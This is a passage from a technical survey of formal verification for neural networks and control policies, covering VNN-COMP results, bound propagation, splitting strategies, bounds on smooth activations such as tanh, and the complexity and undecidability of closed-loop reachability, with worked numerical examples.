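α,β-CROWN uses two methods of this kind, according to Kaulen and colleagues. GCP-CROWN brings general cutting planes into bound propagation, again through multipliers, and BICCOS infers them from the branch-and-bound search. NeuralSAT's record of failed combinations contains similar information in logical form. A cutting plane can do slightly more, because it may also tighten the numerical bound in a case that it doesn't fully exclude.

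In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a violation. In the two-neuron network, the first bound was y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only where x1 > 0.5. After discarding the rest of the square, the verifier finds that both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2. The new upper bound is 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the limit holds without a split. The team reports that the method can reduce problem size and running time by more than half for Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles at its target state.

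### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons?

Input splitting also proves the limit of 2.5 with three closed cases. Halving the range of x1 gives bounds of 1.33 on the left half of the square and 2.67 on the right half. Splitting the right half along x2 then gives a bound of 2.5 on each quarter.

The three cases from neuron splitting also prove a tighter limit of 2, the exact maximum, but input splitting cannot. In a small square of side s at the corner (1, 1), the second neuron is still unstable and the bound is 2 + s/2, which exceeds 2 for any positive s. Even a limit of 2.1 requires squares of side 1/8 at that corner. Input splitting is therefore guaranteed to finish only if the property holds or fails by some margin.

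For many control policies, this is a minor drawback. One input split can narrow the ranges of every neuron in the network and make many of them stable at once. Each case remains a box, so the verifier needs no multipliers. The method also works for activations without on and off phases.

The number of inputs determines whether input splitting is practical. Cutting each input range into 100 pieces gives 10,000 boxes for the two-input Mountain Car policy, and a GPU can process that many together. For the nine-input navigation policies, it would give 10¹⁸ boxes. Verifiers avoid some of this growth by splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive. Neuron splitting is usually better for image networks, which have thousands of inputs. The PyRAT verifier splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both.

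### The annual competition

VNN-COMP is the best available comparison of these tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the teams fix their settings before they see the final test sets. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, however many instances the benchmark contains.

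The 2025 edition of VNN-COMP ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen for 2026. The table gives each tool's place in both years and the share it solved of the 2,699 instances in the 2025 main track.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Solved in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 95% | 1 |
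| NeuralSAT | 2 | 90% | 4 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 78% | 3 |
| CORA | 4 | 69% | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 41% | 5 |
| nnenum | 6 | 59% | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 53% | 12 |

SobolBox relies on sampling and optimisation, so its claims that a property holds are not proofs. The percentages also depend heavily on one sentence-classification benchmark, which supplied 1,080 of the instances. Without it, the winner's share falls to 92%.

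A new tool, Vibecheck, came second in 2026. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Kaulen and colleagues had observed in 2025 that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

SuperSimple, which came ninth in 2026, does not use branch and bound. It searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds, tunes the slopes and then stops, even if it has no answer. Its developer built it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It finished ahead of four tools, including nnenum, but it entered every benchmark and nnenum entered only twelve, so the ranking does not show that splitting is unnecessary.

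### Control benchmarks

Four benchmarks in the 2025 competition concern control. ACAS Xu contains the collision-avoidance networks. LinearizeNN joins a network that generates camera images to a controller that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway, and the tools check whether the controller stays close to a simpler linear model. The other two, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, include the system's dynamics in the network that the tools check. The cersyve properties concern certificates that a system stays safe, and the LSNC-ReLU properties concern the stability of a controlled quadrotor drone.

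| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Tools that solved all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 3 of 7 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 6 of 7 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 1 of 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 80 | 1 of 1 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance of all four. On ACAS Xu, each instance had a limit of 116 seconds, and the three successful tools settled even the five queries on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017. The two benchmarks that include the dynamics were harder for the other tools, although their networks are the smallest. NeuralSAT solved ten of the twelve cersyve instances and PyRAT eight. CORA answered eleven correctly but scored nothing on the benchmark, because its one wrong answer cost more points than the others had earned.

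### What the results imply about tractability

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for the image network with 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of those for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Part of this difference comes from how the instances were chosen. Some properties of the large network involve only one pixel, while the transformer benchmark excludes instances that a simple attack could refute or basic linear bounds could prove.

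The way a network represents its function matters too. A benchmark called Relusplitter takes instances from older benchmarks and rewrites the networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if a neuron is always on and its pre-activation z stays between 0.1 and 1.4, one could replace its output with

ReLU(z − 0.7) − ReLU(0.7 − z) + 0.7

This always equals z, but both new neurons are unstable. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the Relusplitter instances, and PyRAT solved 35%. So a policy can be hard to verify even though an equivalent network would be easy.

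Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests the construction behind the NP-hardness proof by encoding random logical formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Three tools solved all 100 instances. This does not contradict the theorem, since modern logic solvers also solve random formulas of this size easily. Results from two other tools show that proving a property can be much harder than finding a counterexample. PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties, and nnenum found 35 violations and also proved 9.

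### What the choice of benchmarks hides

A high solved fraction means the tools can handle the instances submitted to the competition. Proposers choose the networks and time limits, often after checking that the instances are neither trivial nor hopeless. Participants then vote on which benchmarks count in the main track. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, some with collaborators. In 2026, two benchmarks exceeded the six-hour cap on combined time limits, but the limits in the main track averaged only 141 seconds per instance. An engineer certifying a single policy could let a tool run for weeks, but might also need to check a much wider input region than an image benchmark uses.

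Some answers that earned points were wrong. Every property in SoundnessBench is false, and its designers hid the counterexamples from standard search methods. In 2025, NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 12 of the 50 properties and CORA claimed 18, and the main scoring gave both tools points for these answers. A second count, which allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples, marked all 30 as wrong. It also rejected 19 of the 190 proofs that NNV claimed on an image benchmark where NNV had the highest score. The organisers revised the treatment of rounding in 2026 but still did not require tools to supply proofs that a separate program could check, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal.

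For reinforcement learning, the main thing the benchmarks omit is behavior over time. None of the 2025 benchmark descriptions identifies a network as a policy trained by reinforcement learning, although ACAS Xu comes close. VNN-COMP concentrates on properties of a network on its own, and a separate competition covers the closed loop (Sasaki, 2026). The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks partly fill this gap by including the dynamics, but LSNC-ReLU replaces the real quadrotor equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof about that network applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

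The 2026 competition introduced a specification format that can express non-linear operations and several uses of the same network in one property. Ladner and colleagues list three small control benchmarks in the secondary track that require this format: one on adaptive cruise control and two based on ACAS Xu, with 50 instances each.

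## What changes when the activation is smooth?

The networks in the exact verifiers' experiments use ReLU, but many policies for continuous control use tanh or sigmoid. A motor accepts commands only within certain limits, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, which the controller can scale to the motor's range. Clipping would also keep the command within limits, but its slope is zero outside the range, so gradient-based training gets no signal there, while the slope of tanh is positive everywhere. Hidden layers can be smooth too, as in the Mountain Car policy of Ivanov and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh at the output.

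A tanh used only at the output adds little difficulty to a query about a single decision. Because tanh is increasing, the command stays below 0.9, for example, exactly when the pre-activation stays below about 1.472. If the hidden layers use ReLU, an exact verifier can check the pre-activation limit instead. This substitution does not work when the property concerns the sum of two commands, or when the command feeds into the dynamics.

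Smooth hidden layers are harder to verify. A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier knows the sign of its pre-activation, but tanh never becomes exactly linear, however finely the verifier splits its input range. Its second derivative, −2·tanh(z)·(1 − tanh²(z)), is zero only at z = 0, so the function curves within every interval. The closest equivalent of a stable ReLU neuron is a saturated tanh neuron, whose output is nearly constant. For z above 3, it stays between 0.995 and 1. Whether any algorithm could always give an exact answer is tied to Tarski's open problem, so practical verifiers bound the curve from above and below and try to keep the error small.

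### Tangents and chords

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) gives formulas for enclosing tanh between two lines. The curve is convex (bends upwards) below zero and concave (bends downwards) above zero. Where it is concave, a chord between two points on the curve lies below it and every tangent lies above it. Where it is convex, the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below.

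On the interval from 0 to 1, the chord has slope 0.762 and starts at zero. The tangent at 0.5 has slope 0.786 and starts at 0.069. The gap between them grows from 0.069 at the left end to 0.094 at the right end. The tangent at the midpoint encloses the smallest area because a line's average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint, and no upper bound can be lower than the curve there.

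An interval that crosses zero needs a different construction, because the curve bends both ways. From −1 to 1, the chord lies above tanh on the left half and below it on the right, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual solution for sigmoid, which also works for tanh. The upper line starts on the curve at the left end of the interval and touches the curve again to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero. No algebraic formula gives the touching points, so the verifier finds them by binary search.

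For tanh from −1 to 1, the upper line touches the curve at 0.458. Both lines have slope 0.816, and the gap between them is 0.109 everywhere. If the touching point falls beyond the right end, as it does from −1 to 0.4, the chord is a valid upper bound. A ReLU on the same interval as the first example, −1 to 1, has a triangle of height 0.5, so tanh starts with much tighter bounds. Splitting at zero reverses the comparison, because the ReLU bounds become exact while tanh still has a gap of 0.094 on each half.

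### Which tangent to use

The tightest lines for one neuron may give a looser bound on the whole network, as *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) shows with a small example. The same thing happens in the two-neuron network if tanh replaces its ReLUs:

y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2)

On the square, the true maximum is 2·tanh(1), or about 1.523, at the input (1, 0). Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, and the upper line through the left end touches the curve at 0.77. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.561. The tangent at 1 encloses a larger area for each neuron, but it touches the curve where the maximum occurs. With that tangent for both neurons, the bound is

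y ≤ 2·tanh(1) + 0.84·(x1 − 1)

and since x1 is at most 1, this is the exact maximum.

The choice of bounding lines also matters in larger networks. DeepPoly and CROWN are identical for ReLU but bound sigmoid and tanh with different lines. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepPoly proved 38 of 100 properties of one tanh network, while CROWN proved 18. On another tanh network, DeepPoly proved 16 and CROWN proved 55.

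A verifier can use gradient ascent to tune the lines that bound a smooth activation, as α-CROWN does with the lower slopes of ReLUs. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) treats each bound as a line that rotates around the curve, so choosing the slope also determines the tangent point and the height. Smooth activations usually need two tunable parameters per neuron, one for each line, whereas a ReLU needs one. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, tunes ReLU slopes but uses fixed lines for sigmoid.

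### How many pieces a given precision takes

Splitting the interval from 0 to 1 in half and drawing new lines reduces the largest gap to 0.018 on the left half and 0.024 on the right. The largest gap overall is therefore about a quarter of the original 0.094.

This quadratic rate holds in general. Both bounds are straight lines, so the gap between them is largest at one end of the interval. The chord meets the curve there, so the gap equals the tangent's error. For an interval of width w that doesn't cross zero, this error is at most Mw²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative (0.77 for tanh). Splitting the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal pieces therefore brings the gap below 0.001, and splitting it into a hundred brings the gap below 0.00001.

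Analyzing a hundred pieces would take little computation for a single neuron, but a network with n neurons and k pieces per neuron has up to kⁿ combinations, compared with 2ⁿ for ReLU. Two neurons with ten pieces each already give up to 100 combinations.

### Piecewise-linear bounds in a mixed-integer program

A MILP solver can search these combinations. Ivanov and colleagues used this method as the baseline for their own. In their encoding, each neuron has one binary variable per piece, and the neuron's variables must add up to 1. The variable that equals 1 selects a piece, which restricts the pre-activation to that piece's range and the output to its linear bounds. They used about 100 pieces per sigmoid, so their smallest networks, with 32 neurons, needed about 3,200 binary variables, while a ReLU network of that size needs at most 32. Solving times were also erratic, with a nine-layer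 network taking much less time than an eight-layer one.

The proof is sound only if the pieces enclose the true function. A single piecewise-linear curve that fits tanh closely could be slightly too low where a violation occurs. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces each smooth function with two piecewise-linear ones, an upper and a lower bound. If the solver finds no violation within these bounds, the original system has none either. A violation it finds may be spurious, because the bounds allow values that the function never takes.

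OVERT handles systems with smooth dynamics and a ReLU policy. It first breaks long formulas into simple ones. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes four equations: a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b and d = sin c. The third is already linear, so only the other three need bounds.

Some of the pieces need no binary variables. Where tanh is concave, every tangent is a valid upper bound, and a linear program can include any number of them. But on the interval from 0 to 1, even infinitely many tangents would reduce the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds only from 0.094 to 0.082, because the lower bound is still the chord. To raise the lower bound, the solver has to split the interval.

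### Branch and bound for smooth functions: GenBaB

A fixed grid of 100 pieces wastes computation on neurons that hardly affect the output. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, splits only where a split is expected to help. It is part of α,β-CROWN and runs the usual branch-and-bound loop, with β-CROWN's multipliers for the split conditions. It adds new rules for choosing which neuron to split and where to split that neuron's range.

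GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the bound. The estimate has to be quick, since a network may have thousands of candidates. For each one, GenBaB recomputes only the lines immediately after the neuron, then uses a linear bound on the neuron in terms of the network's inputs. It stored this bound during the first pass, so it doesn't have to work back through the earlier layers. By contrast, a direct generalisation of BaBSR ignores those layers altogether.

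A ReLU has only one useful split point, zero. For a smooth function, GenBaB picks the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines. On the interval from −1 to 1, the area for tanh is 0.22 without a split, 0.16 after a split at zero and 0.15 after a split at 0.6. Zero is therefore not quite the best split point, even though the curve is symmetric. GenBaB computes the best split points in advance and stores them in a table, which took 55 seconds for tanh.

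Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers that were trained the same way but used different activations. For each network, they kept 100 properties that basic CROWN could not prove and an attack could not refute, and allowed 300 seconds per property. The table gives the number proved for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU.

| Activation | No splitting | BaBSR, split in the middle | GenBaB, split in the middle | GenBaB, stored split points |
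|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

For sigmoid and tanh, choosing which neuron to split mattered far more than choosing where to split it, which fits the small difference in area above. GenBaB gains less on larger networks. On a six-layer tanh network, it proved 10 properties, compared with 6 without splitting. On two of eight handwritten-digit networks, it proved no additional properties, probably because the initial bounds were already too loose.

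Shi and colleagues also noticed a problem in the reported results of a 2022 method built on Marabou. Those results included proofs for 96 of 100 images on one sigmoid network, but an attack finds counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of the proofs appear to be wrong.

### A neuron as a differential equation: Verisig

Verisig, the method of Ivanov and colleagues, avoids drawing lines by describing each neuron as a process in time. The slope of the sigmoid σ can be written in terms of its own value, as σ(1 − σ). For a fixed pre-activation z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then g starts at σ(0) = 0.5 and follows the equation

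dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g)

until t = 1, when it equals σ(z). For z = 2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.881. For tanh, the process starts at 0 and follows dg/dt = z(1 − g²).

The whole network then becomes a hybrid system, which follows differential equations within a mode and can jump between modes. Each hidden layer is one mode and lasts one unit of artificial time. When a mode ends, the system computes the next layer's pre-activations from the current values of g, then resets every g to 0.5 and the clock to zero. A layer of N neurons needs 2N variables, because each neuron has a pre-activation and a g.

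This rewriting is exact, so the error comes from the tool that follows the solutions for a whole set of inputs. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow*, which encloses the solutions in an over-approximation and could handle a few hundred neurons per layer. Tools like Flow* already handle physical systems described by differential equations, so one tool can analyse both the policy and the machine it controls. However, a general tool doesn't exploit simple facts about the sigmoid, such as that it always increases.

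### Polynomials with a remainder

Linear bounds lose the curvature of an activation, but a polynomial can keep some of it. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses polynomials to analyse a policy that steers an underwater vehicle. The verifier represents each neuron's value with a Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial and a remainder, an interval that covers all the errors made so far. To add two Taylor models, the verifier adds their polynomials and their remainders. Multiplying them produces terms of higher degree, so it drops the terms above a chosen degree and adds their possible range to the remainder.

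Each activation also needs a polynomial. A Bernstein polynomial of degree k is a weighted average of k + 1 equally spaced samples of the function, with weights that depend on x. For tanh from 0 to 1 and k = 2, the samples are 0, 0.462 and 0.762, and the polynomial is approximately 0.924x − 0.163x². Tanh exceeds this polynomial by at most 0.042, so a remainder from 0 to 0.042 covers the error. The width of that remainder is less than half the gap between the chord and the tangent. A quadratic Taylor polynomial around 0.5 is more accurate here, with an error of at most 0.022, but it requires derivatives. Bernstein polynomials need only function values, so they also work for ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

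To be sound, the remainder has to bound the error at every point of the interval, including points between samples. Dong and colleagues divide the interval into m equal parts, measure the error at the centre of each, take the largest, and add the interval's width divided by m. This is enough because tanh, sigmoid and ReLU never have a slope steeper than 1, and neither do their Bernstein polynomials. The error at any point therefore differs from the error at the nearest centre by at most twice the distance between them, and that distance is at most half the width of a part. With 1,000 parts on the interval from 0 to 1, the added term is 0.001.

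The main difficulty is that the polynomials grow with each layer. A quadratic of a quadratic has degree 4, and a third layer brings this to 8. With nine inputs, a polynomial of degree 4 can have up to 715 terms. Dropping terms keeps the computation manageable, but the remainder that absorbs them is treated as an ordinary interval, which loses information about how neurons depend on the same inputs.

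### Solvers with a tolerance

A delta-complete solver accepts formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions directly and returns one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input violates the original property. The other answer means that a violation exists if the constraints are loosened by a chosen tolerance δ. For example, if the property is that a tanh policy's output stays below 2.5 and δ is 0.01, the solver might return an input where the output is 2.495. Running the network on that input shows whether it violates the original property.

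Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, used such a solver, dReal, on a network with one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons. The network estimates which positions and speeds a simple moving object can reach, so it is not a policy. The solver had to prove that the estimate's error stays below a limit. Proving a limit of 0.30 took 1,367 seconds. When the limit was 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds, but after further training of the network it proved that limit in 2,735 seconds. For the same network, tightening the limit by another tenth, to 0.243, roughly doubled the time to 5,537 seconds. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits network size in practice, and theirs was much smaller than the networks in the GenBaB experiments.

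### Products and softmax

Some networks multiply neuron outputs by each other. An LSTM, a network that carries memory from one input to the next, multiplies sigmoid outputs by tanh outputs. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, computes scores by multiplying pairs of neuron outputs, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and multiplies the weights by other neuron outputs.

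Linear bounds on a product xy can be found by multiplying factors whose signs are known. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then (x + 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0, which gives xy ≥ −x − y − 1. Likewise, (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ x + y − 1. Two similar inequalities bound the product from above. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid bound, so GenBaB tunes the weights by gradient ascent. OVERT avoids products by shifting both variables to make them positive and rewriting their product as exp(log x + log y), but it then has to bound three curves.

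These bounds are loose in the middle. At x = y = 0, they allow any value from −1 to 1, which is the product's whole range. The gap between the upper and lower bounds at the middle is half the width of x's range times the width of y's. Halving both ranges cuts this gap to a quarter but splits the box into four. Reducing the gap from 2 to 0.001 everywhere takes about 2,000 boxes in a uniform grid, whereas tanh needs ten pieces for the same precision on the interval from 0 to 1.

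Softmax turns scores s1, s2, … into positive weights that add up to 1. The first weight is exp(s1) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. With two scores, each between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between 0.119 and 0.881. But if a verifier uses intervals to bound the numerator and denominator separately, it gets an upper limit of 3.69, even though the weight can never exceed 1. This happens because exp(s1) appears in both, and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as independent. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) removes the repetition and gives the exact range.

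The verifier still has to enforce the constraint that the weights add up to 1. If it only bounds each of the two weights separately, with an upper bound of 0.881, it must allow sums as high as 1.76. When each weight multiplies a neuron that equals 1, the products add up to exactly 1, but the verifier can only bound their sum between 0.24 and 1.76.

Shi and colleagues found that splitting helped LSTMs only slightly. For two LSTM image classifiers, it raised the number of properties proved from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 each. It helped four vision transformers much more, from between 1 and 11 proofs to between 49 and 72. But these transformers also contain ReLUs, and splitting the ReLUs alone gave between 47 and 70, so most of the gain didn't come from products or softmax. On a separate set of attention networks, they compared GenBaB with a 2023 method designed around softmax bounds.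 Of 500 properties for the largest network, the softmax method proved 206, α,β-CROWN without splitting proved 176, and GenBaB proved 232. An attack refuted only 18.

### Is a tanh policy harder to verify than a ReLU policy?

The most direct test would be to train the same policy twice, once with ReLU and once with tanh, and run the same verifier on both. Neither Ivanov and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues did this. The GenBaB table comes closest, but it has no row for ReLU, and its rows are hard to compare because each network had its own set of difficult properties.

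In the two-neuron network, whether ReLU or tanh is easier to verify depends on the margin between the limit to be proved and the true maximum. With ReLU, bound propagation gives an upper bound of 3 when the true maximum is 2, and tuning the slopes doesn't help. With tanh, the standard bounding lines give 1.561 when the true maximum is 1.523. Proving a limit 5% above the true maximum requires splitting with ReLU but not with tanh. If the limit equals the maximum, the ReLU proof needs only three cases, because the bound in each is exactly 2. The tanh bound can reach the exact maximum only because one tangent happens to suit both neurons. Otherwise, a verifier can keep splitting a tanh network indefinitely without proving a limit that has no margin.

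## Why is a policy in a loop harder to analyse than the network alone?

In a closed loop, each decision changes the state on which the policy bases its next decision. Running the loop for T steps is therefore like running a single network made of T copies of the policy, with the dynamics between them. This network gets deeper with every step, so even a tiny policy can become hard to analyse.

### Unrolling the loop

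Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1, the dynamics are x' = x + u (where x' is the next state), and the policy is u = ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2). In this range x equals ReLU(x), so one step of the loop computes

x' = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

Mathematicians call this function the tent map because its graph has two linear pieces, one rising from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1/2 and the other falling back to 0. The first step stretches each half of the interval over the whole range, and the second step folds that range again, so the graph after two steps has two peaks and four pieces. Each further step doubles the number of pieces, so T steps give 2ᵀ. At T = 20 the unrolled network has only 40 ReLUs, but its graph has 1,048,576 pieces. A single hidden layer of 40 ReLUs with one input could make at most 41 pieces.

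The number of pieces still doesn't determine how hard a particular question is. Checking one step is enough to prove that the state never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, because the tent map sends that interval into itself. It is harder to determine where in the interval the state will be. Each step doubles the distance between two nearby states on the same side of 1/2, so a starting range only two millionths wide covers the whole interval after 20 steps. This growth comes from the map itself, so even a verifier with no approximation error would compute the same range.

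A verifier can analyse the unrolled network directly, as Amir and colleagues did when they put twelve copies of a navigation policy into one query. However, unrolling several steps at once can skip the steps in between. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a method that computes the reachable set m steps ahead. That computation alone would cover only steps m, 2m, 3m and so on, so the method also computes the reachable sets for 1 to m − 1 steps ahead.

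### Policies that run forever

Some safety requirements have no end time. For a linear loop, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether one given state ever leads to another. Varonka and Watanabe (2025) credit this algorithm to Kannan and Lipton in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*. For a loop with a ReLU policy, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

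*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this by turning computer programs into policies. The programs have numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is already zero), jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it will ever stop.

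The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters, c0 and c1. The network computes the next state, and the dynamics simply adopt the network's output. A few ReLUs are enough for each instruction. For example,

a = ReLU(p − 4) − 2·ReLU(p − 5) + ReLU(p − 6)

is 1 on line 5 and 0 on every other line. If line 5 adds 1 to c0, the next state is (p + a, c0 + a, c1). If line 5 instead jumps to line 2 when c0 is zero, the next line number is p + a − 4·ReLU(a − c0). On line 5 this gives 2 if c0 is zero and 6 otherwise.

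If the loop starts at (0, 0, 0) and the unsafe states are those on the "stop" line, the loop reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program stops. A verifier that could settle every such query could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Schilling and Zimmermann's network has only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Researchers already knew that sufficiently complex dynamics make the problem undecidable even without a controller. Here the dynamics add no difficulty, so all of it comes from applying the network repeatedly.

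The counters in this proof can grow without limit, but the difficulty remains when variables stay within a range, as a real machine's speed or angle does. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, showed that repeating a piecewise linear function of two variables can carry out any computation. Such a function can jump where two pieces meet, which a ReLU network cannot do, but Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability*, state the undecidability result for continuous functions whose variables stay between 0 and 1. Since ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, the result applies to ReLU policies with only two state variables. The variables can stay in a small range because their digits, which can go on forever, serve as the memory.

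The one-variable problem is still open even for functions with two pieces, according to Varonka and Watanabe, whose definition allows jumps. Some individual cases are easy. If the tent map starts at a fraction with denominator q, every later state is also a multiple of 1/q. Only q + 1 such values lie between 0 and 1, so the state must eventually repeat, and a finite simulation settles the question.

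Undecidability affects safe and unsafe policies differently. If the dynamics are piecewise linear, a verifier can check horizons of one step, then two, and so on, and will eventually find any violation, but if the policy is safe, the search never ends. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that this search would find any violation for a broad class of dynamics, including systems that switch between several linear rules, such as models of adaptive cruise control.

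Proofs over unlimited time are still possible for particular policies. If every trajectory moves towards a fixed point, for example, then after some time all of them are closer to that point than the unsafe state is, so only the steps before then need checking. Varonka and Watanabe use this argument for Bellman operators, the functions that reinforcement learning applies repeatedly to compute the value of each state. Other proofs, such as those in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), use an invariant, which is a set of states that the loop can never leave. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves that an aircraft controller that avoids collisions by climbing or descending is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and identifies the regions with counterexamples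 in others.

### A fixed horizon

The question becomes decidable if the loop runs for a limited number of steps or rounds its state after each step. Bazille and colleagues prove the following results for continuous piecewise linear loops with two or more variables:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can any start reach the unsafe region within T steps? | NP-complete |
| Does every start reach the goal region within T steps? | coNP-complete |
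| Can any start reach the unsafe region at any time, with rounding? | PSPACE-complete |

A violation within T steps has a short certificate, as it does for one decision. The certificate lists which linear piece applies at each step, and a linear program checks whether any starting state follows that sequence. In these results, a horizon of 1,000 counts as 1,000 symbols of input, so "polynomial" means polynomial in T. Rounding makes the number of states finite, but it can still be very large. Two 32-bit variables have about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values, and a trajectory could visit a large share of them before repeating.

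Bazille and colleagues prove that the first problem is NP-hard by translating the subset-sum problem into it. Subset-sum asks whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target. Suppose the list is 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 9. The digits of one state variable record whether to use each number, and the other variable stores the position in the list and the running total. Each step reads one digit and adds the corresponding number if the digit stands for "use". The choices "use, skip, use" give 3 + 6 = 9 after three steps. Most points in the starting region do not represent valid choices, so the function also has to keep them from reaching the target. The input 0.5 caused a similar problem in the NP-hardness proof of Katz and colleagues.

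A query with a fixed horizon is therefore in the same complexity class as a query about one decision, but it is much larger. A policy with 20 unstable neurons has about a million activation patterns for one decision and up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, for ten. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents a method that limits this growth for recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. The method can compute exact reachable sets without unrolling. To save time, the user can limit the number of on/off choices it keeps. It then relaxes some of the unstable neurons, chosen by the areas of their triangles.

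### How errors compound

An approximate verifier usually encloses the reachable set in a simpler set after each step, then starts the next step from the simpler set. Any error in one step therefore enlarges the input to the next. This can make a stable loop appear unstable.

For example, suppose the dynamics are x' = x + u and the policy is

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

This simplifies to u = −0.5x, so each step halves the state. If x starts between −r and r, it lies between −r/2 and r/2 after one step.

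Suppose a verifier computes the range of u and then adds it to the range of x. The exact range of u is −r/2 to r/2, so its range for x' is −1.5r to 1.5r. The computed bound on the radius grows by half at every step, while the real radius shrinks by half. The network bounds are exact, so a more precise network verifier would not help. The error comes from ignoring that u is negative whenever x is positive.

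Bound propagation avoids much of this error by expressing the bounds on u in terms of x. Each ReLU has the upper line of its triangle and a lower line with slope α. Substituting these lines into the policy gives

x' ≤ (0.75 − α/2)·x + r/4

The right-hand side is largest at x = r, where it equals (1 − α/2)·r. The lower bound is its mirror image, so each step multiplies the radius by 1 − α/2. Starting from a radius of 1, the results are:

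| Method | Factor per step | Radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| u bounded separately from x | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The largest bound is three times the true radius after one step and 59,049 times after ten. If the safe limit is 2, the first method fails to prove safety at the second step, when its bound reaches 2.25. The lower slope, α, also matters much more than it would for one decision. Slopes of 0 and 1 enclose equal areas around each ReLU here, so minimising area doesn't determine which to use. But with α = 1 the verifier can prove that the state approaches zero, while with α = 0 it can only prove that the state doesn't grow.

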